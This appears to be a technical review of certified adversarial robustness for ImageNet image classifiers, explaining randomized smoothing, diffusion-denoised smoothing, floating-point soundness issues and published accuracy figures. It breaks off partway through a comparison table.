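# Certified adversarial robustness on ImageNet since 2021: diffusion-denoised smoothing and Lipschitz networks

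## What a robustness certificate on ImageNet says

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers often compare classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Neural networks now label most of its test photographs correctly, but someone who knows the network can usually compute a change to a photograph, too faint to notice, that makes the network return a wrong label. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof, computed for one classifier and one picture, that no change within a stated distance alters the label.

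Two research groups independently found the effect, in papers from 2013 and 2014. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one of the two methods covered here, stresses that these perturbations are very different from ordinary noise, because they take little computation to find but random noise of the same size almost never has the same effect. A classifier that correctly classifies grainy photographs may therefore still fail on a perturbation designed for it.

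### Threat models and norms

A proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do. This is the threat model: the set of changes to an input that an attacker is assumed able to make. In the work discussed here the attacker knows the network completely, including its weights, and may add any perturbation δ to the image as long as the size of δ stays within a radius ε. Two measures of size dominate. With δ₁ to δ_d standing for the changes to the d individual pixel values, they are

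- the L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), the Euclidean length of the perturbation;
- the L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single value.

Pixel values run from 0 to 1 throughout, so an L∞ radius of 4/255 allows each value to change by at most 4 steps on the usual 8-bit scale of 0 to 255.

Real attackers may go outside such sets. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the standard public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, uses radii small enough that the true label should stay the same, and treats robustness within them as necessary but not sufficient. If a classifier changes its answer when a photograph has not visibly changed, it is wrong on at least one of the two versions.

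### How large the radii are

Certified radii are hard to interpret until converted into changes to a picture. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. Changing every value by the same amount t therefore gives a perturbation of L2 length 388t. With values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by 0.5/388, about a third of one grey level. It also allows a single value to change by half its range if the others stay fixed.

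Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so an attacker could not save a change of a third of a level. In whole levels, an L2 radius of 0.5 lets the attacker shift about 16,000 of the 150,528 values by one level each, leaving the rest unchanged. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives similar examples for a radius of 1.0, in which the attacker changes one value by 255 levels, ten by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8.

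Work on Lipschitz networks mostly uses an L2 radius of 36/255, about 0.14, while work on randomized smoothing uses L2 radii from 0.5 to 3. Work that tests robustness with attacks, without proving it, mostly uses an L∞ radius of 4/255. *RobustBench* set this radius for ImageNet, and *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, still uses it.

| Radius | Where it is used | Change if all values move equally | Largest change to one value | Greatest L2 length |
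|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 36/255 | Lipschitz networks | 0.09 grey levels | 36 grey levels | 0.14 |
| L2 0.5 | smoothing | 0.33 grey levels | 127.5 grey levels | 0.5 |
| L2 3 | smoothing | 2 grey levels | full range | 3 |
| L∞ 4/255 | attacks | 4 grey levels | 4 grey levels | 6.1 |

The last row deserves attention. Moving every value by 4/255 gives an L2 length of 388 × 4/255, or about 6.1. That is twelve times the smallest of the usual smoothing radii and 43 times the usual Lipschitz radius. The general rule for this image size is

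‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 388 ‖δ‖∞,

so a proof for L2 radius r also covers L∞ radius r/388, and no more than that in general unless the proof uses further facts about the network. A certificate at L2 0.5 covers an L∞ radius of a third of a grey level, against the four grey levels of the attack benchmark. Neither set contains the other, however: the L2 allowance of 0.5 includes large changes to a handful of values, which L∞ 4/255 rules out. A certified figure under one norm and an attacked figure under the other answer different questions, and one cannot subtract them to get a "gap".

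These radii are not trivial, though they look small. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) note in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* that modern classifiers with no defence often drop to nearly 0% accuracy under adversarial perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.5.

### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed images. True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the radius. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, because there are too many possible perturbations to check, so researchers bound it from above and below.

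Attacked accuracy is the share of test images still classified correctly after the strongest attack tried within the radius. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the radius, computes the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest, takes a small step that way, moves back to the nearest permitted point if the step went outside the radius, and repeats. AutoAttack, the standard tool on the *RobustBench* leaderboard, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images still classified correctly after the earlier ones.

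An attack that changes a correct label proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed attack does not rule out a perturbation that would succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a wide residual network whose accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet validation images at L∞ 4/255 was 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack.

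Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is also a proof of stability within the radius. Every image in this share is truly robust, but a robust image may be missing from it because the proof technique was too crude. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. For one model, one norm and one radius, then,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

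Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, an attack breaks 250 of those, and a certifier proves 400 stable. The true robust accuracy then lies between 40% and 55%. The remaining 150 correctly labeled images are undecided, since a better attack might break some of them and a better proof might certify others. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, likewise describes attacks as giving an over-estimate of robust accuracy and verification as giving an under-estimate.

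The width of the undecided band depends heavily on how the network was trained. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) compares both bounds on five networks. One network, trained on adversarial examples, appeared robust under attack, but the certificate's upper bound on its error was far above the error PGD found. Only the network trained to optimize the certificate was both robust and close to provably robust. Croce and colleagues left lower bounds out of their leaderboard because certified methods often badly underestimate the robustness of networks that weren't trained for certification.

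Deterministic certificates hold with certainty, but probabilistic ones rely on random sampling and have a small stated probability of being wrong, so a lower bound based on them is not certain either. Sampling is also slow, so researchers often certify only a subset of the test images. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000, which gives a figure near 70% a standard error of roughly 1.5 percentage points, so differences of a point or two between papers may be noise.

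### Stable is not the same as correct

A certificate applies to whatever label the classifier gives, even a wrong one. If a network confidently labels a wolf a husky, a certificate for that photograph guarantees that the network will keep giving that label under every change within the certified radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this radius bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, although papers often describe it as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the picture is already an adversarial example, that nearest input may have the correct label.

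A classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class is certifiably robust everywhere, but useless. Certified accuracy, as researchers report it, accounts for this by counting an image only if the label is also right. With equally many test images per category, the constant classifier would score 0.1% on ImageNet at every radius. But that check needs the true labels, which a user in the field doesn't have. The user receives an answer and a radius, and has to judge from the classifier's general record whether the answer is likely to be right.

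Brau and colleagues point out that robustness and the ability to prove it can each exist without the other. A network may be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because the distance from any input to its decision boundary has a simple formula, but the certified radii may be tiny.

### Why researchers wanted proofs

Researchers began to demand proofs because defences that reported high accuracy against known attacks kept failing against better ones. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference that year, none of which offered a proof. Seven of them worked largely by spoiling the gradient, which attacks use to work out how to change an input. This made the inputs that fool the network harder to find but did not remove them. Using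 attacks that estimated the missing gradient, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

Defences continued to fail even after testing improved. By 2020, nearly all researchers who proposed a defence tested it against attacks designed for it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented all thirteen defences they selected from recent conferences, using already well-known tools.

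A standard test can greatly overestimate a defence's robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, re-tested a defence on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. The standard AutoAttack test left it at 62% accuracy. PGD with 500 steps lowered that to 54%, crafting the perturbations on a simplified copy of the defence lowered it to 33%, and averaging gradients over the defence's randomness, with some further tuning, lowered it to about 11%. The defence's author found a bug in the first version of this evaluation that made the perturbations larger than the rules allowed. Such errors can make a defence look worse than it is, so a reported accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if the perturbations stayed within the allowed radius.

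Adversarial training is the one family of defences without proofs that has withstood later attacks. It trains a network to correctly label perturbed images found by an attack. The aim is to choose weights that minimise the worst loss an attacker can cause within the radius, but an attack such as PGD only approximates that worst case, so the method gives no proof. Athalye and colleagues found no spoiled gradients in its standard form, and Zhang and colleagues name it as the notable exception among unproven defences that were later broken. Models trained this way supply most of the attacked accuracies on ImageNet, which range from 26% to 64% in *VanillaBench*. The record of broken defences is therefore a weaker argument against these numbers than against a new and untested idea. Even so, as Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one perturbation that works, while a defender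 has to show that none exists, which no list of failed attacks can do.

### Why exact verification does not reach ImageNet

A complete verification method checks a trained network exhaustively and always either proves that no harmful perturbation exists or establishes that one does. Such methods work on small networks but are hard to scale. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we know which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function and the worst perturbation is easy to find. But every unit that a perturbation could switch doubles the number of cases, and fifty such units already give about 10¹⁵. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of explosion in the worst case. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no complete method had gone beyond networks of about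 100,000 activations, and that even those networks had needed a form of training that limited what they could learn.

Incomplete methods save time by leaving some cases undecided. They replace the exact set of outputs a perturbation can cause with a larger, simpler set that encloses it. If every output in the larger set gives the same label, the method certifies the image; otherwise it returns no verdict. The enclosing set is often much too large, so many robust images get no certificate. Li and colleagues also cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method would find. In their survey, methods that analyse ordinary networks in this way reached at most Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

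These limits apply to arbitrary networks, and two methods avoid them by building a classifier that is easy to certify. Randomized smoothing runs an ordinary classifier on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. A small change to the image can change the vote only by a limited amount, so a clear majority yields a probabilistic certificate. A Lipschitz network's architecture limits how fast its scores can change as the input changes, so a large enough lead of the top score over the runner-up yields a deterministic certificate after a single run. Of the two, only smoothing worked on full-size ImageNet in 2019.

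## Randomized smoothing: how votes over noisy copies give a guarantee

In randomized smoothing, an ordinary network called the base classifier f labels noisy copies of a picture, and the smoothed classifier g returns the most frequent label. The noise added to each pixel value is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, called the noise level.

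Before Cohen and colleagues, Lécuyer and colleagues had certified an ImageNet classifier this way using inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how much a randomized computation reveals about its input. A second group then improved their bound, but both guarantees were smaller than necessary. The 2019 theorem by Cohen and colleagues gives the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify, and later work on ImageNet builds on it.

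### From a vote share to a radius

Let p be the probability that f gives the winning label to a random noisy copy of an image. If p is above one half, g returns the same label for every image within an L2 distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A vote share of 50% gives a radius of zero, since Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. A share of 84% gives a radius of σ, 97.7% gives 2σ and 99.87% gives 3σ.

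The full theorem also uses the runner-up's probability q, and the radius is then (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Setting q to its largest possible value, 1 − p, gives the shorter formula. This usually reduces the radius only slightly, since Cohen and colleagues observed that most of the votes not cast for the winner go to the runner-up.

The proof starts from the fact that a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ and leaves its shape unchanged. Suppose we know only that f gives the winning label to a share p of the original cloud. Which f would give that label to the smallest share of the shifted cloud? It would withhold the label wherever the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original one. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst possible f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ,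 with the winning label on the near side and another label beyond it. (This is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics about the best test for telling two distributions apart.)

With that boundary, the winning label's share falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). No other base classifier with the same starting share can lose more votes, so the guarantee holds for all of them. Put differently, the quantity Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ when the image moves by δ.

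The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or design, which is why smoothing scales to ImageNet. But certifying a radius larger than R requires more information about f, because for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares would give a smoothed classifier that changes its answer. The true radius for a particular network may be much larger than R. Cohen and colleagues construct an f whose smoothed version returns the same label everywhere, although the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

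### From counted votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Classify n fresh noisy copies, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute from this count a lower bound on p that has at most a probability α of being too high. The usual α is 0.001.
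4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate label and the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise abstain.

The second set has to be fresh because the winning label may have won partly by luck, and reusing the first set could then make the estimate too high. The bound in step 3 is normally the Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one has probability exactly α.

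Suppose σ is 0.5 and the candidate wins 9,900 of 10,000 votes. The raw share is 99%, but with α = 0.001 the lower bound is about 98.65%. Φ⁻¹(0.9865) is about 2.21, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.21, or about 1.1. Using the raw share would give 1.16. In the worst case, a perturbation of length 0.5 would lower the winner's share to about 89%, one of length 1.0 to about 58%, and one of length 1.1 to about 50%.

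The procedure abstains when it has too few votes to establish that the candidate class has a majority. For instance, 10,000 votes are too few if the candidate's true share is 50.2%. Abstentions count as failures in certified accuracy.

A user who wants only a label needs far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues use a separate prediction procedure that compares the top two labels and abstains unless one is clearly ahead. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, with 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per image, was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it was right on 69% and abstained on 1%. Most of the images it abstained on with 100 copies were ones the smoothed classifier gets wrong anyway.

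### The ceiling that sampling imposes

Even a perfect vote certifies only a limited radius. If the true share is p, the chance that all n copies receive the same label is pⁿ. After a unanimous vote, the lower bound is therefore the value at which pⁿ = α, and the largest radius the procedure can return is

R_max = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For α = 0.001 the formula gives these ceilings:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p after a unanimous vote | Ceiling | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
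|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.5σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.5σ | 0.62 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.2σ | 0.80 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.8σ | 0.95 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.3σ | 1.09 | 2.2 | 4.3 |

Increasing the number of noisy copies from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the ceiling on the certified radius, R_max, by only a fifth, and the next tenfold increase adds even less. A Gaussian curve falls off so steeply that each increase in radius requires p to be much closer to 1, and only more samples can establish that. Even a constant classifier, whose true radius is infinite, can't be certified beyond R_max. In graphs of certified accuracy against radius, each curve slopes down gently and then drops to zero at R_max.

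### Choosing the noise level

Raising σ increases the largest radius that can be certified and lowers the vote share needed for a given radius. To certify a radius of 0.5, the winning class needs 97.7% of the votes at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.5 and 69.1% at σ = 1.0.

More noise also hides more of the picture. At σ = 0.5, the typical change to a pixel value is 127 grey levels out of 255. The noise added to a 224 × 224 colour image has an L2 length of about 194, more than a hundred times the certified radius in the example above. People can still recognise many such pictures, but the fine details that distinguish similar categories disappear. Cohen and colleagues measured the effect on 500 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and 100,000 noisy copies per image. The table gives the share of images certified at each L2 radius.

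| Noise level | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

No row is best at every radius. Papers usually report the best noise level for each radius, so a line of published results may combine figures from two or three different classifiers. A user also can't simply pick the best σ for each image, because the proof compares votes at two nearby images under the same noise. Methods that vary σ between images need an extra argument, which a later section covers.

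The base classifier must also be accurate on noisy images. A network trained only on clean photographs has had no training on images like these copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images at the same σ. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares ImageNet classifiers trained with and without noise. At σ = 0.5, with no adversarial perturbation, ordinary smoothing classified 0.4% of images correctly when the classifier was trained without noise and 56.5% when it was trained with noise.

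### ImageNet results before diffusion models

Between 2019 and early 2022, most progress came from better ways to train the base classifier. SmoothAdv (2019) trained it on adversarial examples computed against the smoothed classifier. MACER (Zhai et al., 2020) used no adversarial examples and instead trained the network to enlarge the certified radius directly. DRT (Yang et al., 2021) trained several networks together and smoothed their combined output. The table shows the published figures, collected by Carlini et al., with the same classifier's clean accuracy in brackets.

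| Method | Certified at L2 0.5 | Certified at L2 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lécuyer and colleagues, 2019 | 16% (33%) | not reported |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% (67%) | 12% (44%) |
| SmoothAdv, 2019 | 56% (65%) | 20% (40%) |
| MACER, 2020 | 57% (68%) | 14% (48%) |
| DRT, 2021 | 46.8% (52.2%) | 23.4% (49.8%) |

The best result at radius 0.5 rose by 8 percentage points in the year after Cohen and colleagues' paper and then stayed there. The best result at radius 3 nearly doubled, but from a low base. A certificate at radius 3 with σ = 1.0 requires the correct label to win at least 99.87% of the votes on images that are mostly noise, and few photographs are unambiguous enough to meet that threshold. The method that did best at radius 3 did worse at radius 0.5 than plain noise training had done two years earlier.

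Clean accuracy hardly changed. The best smoothed classifiers labeled about two thirds of unperturbed images correctly, while an undefended network that Carlini and colleagues used in 2022 labeled 88.6% correctly. Clean accuracy is the upper limit on every certified accuracy in the table, and raising it required training a large modern network on noisy images, once for each noise level σ.

### Separating the denoiser from the classifier

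Salman and colleagues proposed a way around this retraining in 2020. In denoised smoothing, a separate network, the denoiser, first tries to remove the noise from each copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned picture:

f(x + noise) = classifier(denoiser(x + noise)).

Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any f, so the denoiser and the classifier together can serve as the base classifier without a new proof. The certificate stays valid even if the denoiser is unreliable. If the denoiser removes too little noise or adds false details, the classifier's votes spread across more classes and the radius shrinks.

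The first results were poor. Salman and colleagues trained their own denoisers, for which Carlini and colleagues report certified accuracy of 33% at radius 0.5, 14% at 1.0 and 6% at 1.5. MACER's certified accuracy at 0.5 was 24 points higher. Clean accuracy for the 0.5 result was 60%, so denoised images were evidently still hard for a classifier trained on clean ones.

The design mattered more than these numbers because it split one difficult training problem into two that other researchers were already working on for other reasons. An improvement in either part could raise certified accuracy without retraining the other. In 2022, researchers began using diffusion models as the denoiser.

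### A guarantee that may fail, at a high price

Smoothing's certificates are probabilistic. With α = 0.001, up to one certificate in a thousand may rest on an unlucky sample. Lowering α reduces this risk with little loss of radius. With 100,000 unanimous votes, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. The effect on reported accuracy is also small. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that converts the share of images certified into a lower bound on the share that are truly robust. Applied to their 49% on 500 images, it gives about 48% with 99.9% confidence.

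A less familiar weakness is that the theorem describes an ideal smoothed classifier with exact probabilities, while a deployed system estimates them by sampling. Near the edge of the certified radius, the winning label's true probability may be barely above one half. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can search for such images to make the prediction procedure abstain most of the time, though it will rarely return a wrong label. If abstaining also counts as a failure, the user would need a stricter certificate that keeps the winning label's lead above some minimum.

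The objection about computing time is harder to answer. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 images of the standard validation set would take about 64 days for a single noise level. Larger networks take longer to compute each vote, and denoised smoothing also runs a denoiser for each one.

Voráček's 2024 method reduces certification time by using tighter confidence intervals and stopping sampling once the result is clear. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, it took 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 123.5 for the standard procedure, and certified almost the same share of images at radius 0.5 (45.6% versus 45.4%). The method still samples votes from the actual classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged.

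### Replacing the votes with a formula

Laplace-bridged smoothing, which Lin and colleagues put forward in April 2026, goes further and does without the noisy copies. It works from one clean pass through the network:

1. Run the image through the network and compute how the features just before the last layer would respond to a very small change in the input.
2. Extend that response in a straight line to the full noise, and add an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights. The class scores then approximately follow a Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread a formula gives.
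3. Replace this with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of class probabilities. The conversion is the "Laplace bridge" of the name, and it ignores correlations between the scores of different classes.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, which is cheap, and count how often the leading class comes out on top. Put the lower bound from this count into R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

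On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, Lin and colleagues report certified accuracy of 58.2% at radius 0.5 and 46.5% at radius 1.0. They say their method takes 10.8 seconds per image, involves no training on noise, and preserves the formal guarantee.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem is not enough to support that claim. The theorem requires a lower bound on the share of real noisy copies that f assigns to the winning label, but the confidence bound in step 4 covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. It does not cover the error of the straight-line approximation, which Lin and colleagues justify for small noise, although noise at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194 on an image of this size. It also does not cover the error from replacing the Gaussian with the Dirichlet. Lin and colleagues prove that this error shrinks as the spread of the scores shrinks, but the procedure subtracts nothing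 from p to allow for it. The straight line also changes from one image to the next, whereas the theorem compares votes of one fixed base classifier.

The paper's own results give reason to doubt the new method's ImageNet figures. A radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 requires a vote share of at least 84.1%, and the method estimates that the correct label reaches that share on 58.2% of images. Under ordinary smoothing of a classifier trained without noise, the correct label won a provable majority on only 0.4%. With 100,000 real votes per image, sampling error cannot explain the difference. If both figures come from the same network, as the description of the experiment suggests, the new method is not estimating the vote share in the theorem. Its ImageNet figures are better read as estimates under a simplified model of the network than as certified accuracy in the sense used for the other results here.

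### When rounding breaks the proof

The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after every operation. Voráček and Hein (2022) showed in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that this can produce badly wrong certificates.

Their simplest example classifies a single pixel value x. The base classifier subtracts 210/255 from x, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals x exactly and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it always returns 1. On a computer, in their run, it returned 1 for every noisy copy of 210/255 but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The smoothed classifier therefore returns 1 at 210/255 and 0 at 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, or 1.26 with a cruder confidence bound, even though the prediction changes at 0, which is 0.82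 away. The proof depends on the noise distributions around the two points overlapping, but after rounding they contain partly different numbers, which a classifier can tell apart.

The same trick works on whole images. Voráček and Hein built a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, grouped into two classes. The standard procedure certifies it as 100% accurate at radius 3, even though every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company that knew the test set could use a similar classifier to pass an official robustness check.

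In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked classifiers that had not been manipulated. They searched just inside the computed radius for images that receive a different label. Against smoothing on handwritten digits from MNIST, they succeeded in up to 21.11% of attempts with α set to 0.1%. For neural networks, they counted an attack as successful if the perturbation's length was no larger than the radius, but they computed that length with rounding too. On linear classifiers trained on the same digits, they also applied a stricter test that bounds the true length, and the highest success rate fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. Many of these violations concern distant decimal places. They refute the claim of a strict proof, but they are not evidence that an ordinary network's certified radii are substantially too large.

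Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic, which carries an upper and a lower limit through every calculation and reports the smaller radius. They demonstrate it on linear classifiers. For smoothing specifically, Voráček and Hein propose rounding each noisy picture to whole grey levels before it reaches the network. They draw the rounded values directly, using random integers and exactly computed probabilities. Since the theorem allows any base classifier, the rounding step can count as part of f, and the proof holds again. In the one-pixel example, the certified radius drops to 0.6, which is short of the point with the other label.

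The repair adds almost no computing time if the same noise is used for all test images. With 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image, the repaired procedure took 8.67 seconds per image and the usual one took 8.65. Drawing new noise for each image raised the time to 129 seconds in the tested implementation. Reusing noise keeps each certificate valid, but one unlucky draw may affect many images. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the two procedures' certified accuracies differed by at most 0.4 percentage points at every radius tested. The published figures are therefore probably about right for networks that weren't designed to exploit rounding, but a certificate from an untrusted supplier should come from the repaired procedure.

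## Diffusion models as off-the-shelf denoisers

A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise from images and is usually used to generate new images from pure noise. In June 2022, Carlini and colleagues used one as the denoiser in denoised smoothing and called the method diffusion denoised smoothing (DDS). They combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier, without further training. They say the method needs no new technical ideas, and it fits in fewer than 15 lines of code. On ImageNet, it raised the best certified accuracy at L2 radius 0.5 from 57% to 71.1%.

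Lee had already linked diffusion models to smoothing in 2021, but reached only 41% at that radius. Carlini and colleagues think the diffusion models of the time were probably not good enough.

### What a diffusion model learns

To train a diffusion model, researchers take a clean picture x, pick a random timestep t and mix the picture with Gaussian noise:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε.

Here ε is noise with standard deviation 1 in every pixel value. The number α_t comes from a fixed schedule and falls from about 1 to about 0 as t increases, so early timesteps give a nearly clean picture and late ones almost pure noise. The network receives x_t and t, and training adjusts its weights so that its estimate of x has a small squared error. Most current models estimate the noise instead of the picture, but one follows from the other. If the noise estimate is ε̂, then the picture estimate is

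x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t.

A single network therefore learns to denoise at every noise level on the schedule. It trains on independent Gaussian noise added to each pixel value, the same kind of noise that smoothing uses.

### Matching the two kinds of noise

The two noise models differ in one respect. Smoothing adds noise to the picture and leaves the picture's own contrast alone, giving x + σε. The diffusion formula also shrinks the picture by √α_t. To convert one into the other, multiply the smoothed copy by √α_t:

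√α_t · (x + σε) = √α_t · x + √α_t · σ · ε.

The picture now has the right weight. The noise has the right weight if √α_t · σ = √(1 − α_t). Squaring both sides and dividing by α_t gives

σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t, or equivalently α_t = 1 / (1 + σ²).

Since α_t falls steadily with t, one timestep comes closest to satisfying this, and DDS runs the diffusion model at that timestep. Some schedules allow an exact formula for t, and for others a program can step through the timesteps until the ratio reaches σ².

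The noise level must also be converted, because work on certification scales pixel values from 0 to 1, while diffusion models expect values from −1 to 1. Stretching the range doubles every distance, including the noise, so a noise level of σ on the usual scale is 2σ for the diffusion model. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) multiply the noisy picture's pixel values by 2, subtract 1, and choose the timestep at which (2σ)² = (1 − α_t)/α_t. The table applies this conversion to the three usual noise levels. Its last column uses a common schedule in which α_t follows a squared cosine, but omits the schedule's small offset.

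| Noise level σ | On the −1 to 1 scale | α_t | Weight of the picture | Weight of the noise | Position in the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 70% |

Carlini and colleagues halve any radius computed on the stretched scale, which is necessary before comparing it with other published radii. Forgetting to halve it would double every certified radius and make the claimed guarantees unsound, whereas choosing the timestep for σ instead of 2σ would only make the denoiser work badly and lower the certified accuracy.

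### The procedure, step by step

To certify one picture at noise level σ, DDS goes through these steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Stretch the values to the range −1 to 1 and multiply them by √α_t.
3. Run the diffusion model once, at the matching timestep, and take its estimate x̂ of the clean picture.
4. Classify x̂ with the ordinary classifier and record the label.
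5. Repeat with fresh noise thousands of times, count the labels, and turn the winner's share into a radius with the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

Steps 2 to 4, along with any resizing between the denoiser and the classifier, make up the base classifier f. The timestep depends only on σ, so f is the same function for every image, as the smoothing theorem requires.

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used Dhariwal and Nichol's 552-million-parameter diffusion model, which is class-unconditional, meaning that it does not take the picture's label as input. The classifier was BEiT-L, a 305-million-parameter transformer that labels 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet validation pictures correctly. They certified 1,000 randomly chosen test pictures, using 10,000 noisy copies of each.

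### Accuracy at each noise level

The table gives the share of those 1,000 pictures that DDS classified correctly and certified at each L2 radius.

| Noise level | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8% | **71.1%** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | **54.3%** | **38.1%** | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | **29.5%** | **13.1%** |

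At every noise level, DDS has clean accuracy 16 to 20 points higher than the ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images. At σ = 0.25, its clean accuracy is only about 6 points lower than that of an undefended BEiT-L.

Bold entries mark the best value at each radius. The row with 71.1% at radius 0.5 has no certificates at radius 1.0. The middle row is the more balanced choice, since it is 3 points lower at 0.5 but covers radii up to 1.5.

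With 10,000 copies and the usual α of 0.001, certifying a radius of 2σ allows about 180 votes for other labels, and certifying 3σ allows only 3. The 3σ limit applies to the entries at radius 1.5 for σ = 0.5 and radius 3.0 for σ = 1.0.

### Comparison with earlier methods

The next table compares these results with the best earlier figure at each radius from Carlini and colleagues' comparison. "Boosting" is a 2022 method by Horváth and colleagues that smooths the combined output of several networks, as DRT does. The last column contains a second measurement of DDS from *DensePure*, in which Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) reran the method with the same diffusion model and classifier as a baseline for their own variant.

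| L2 radius | DDS, original | Best earlier result | Difference in points | DDS, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
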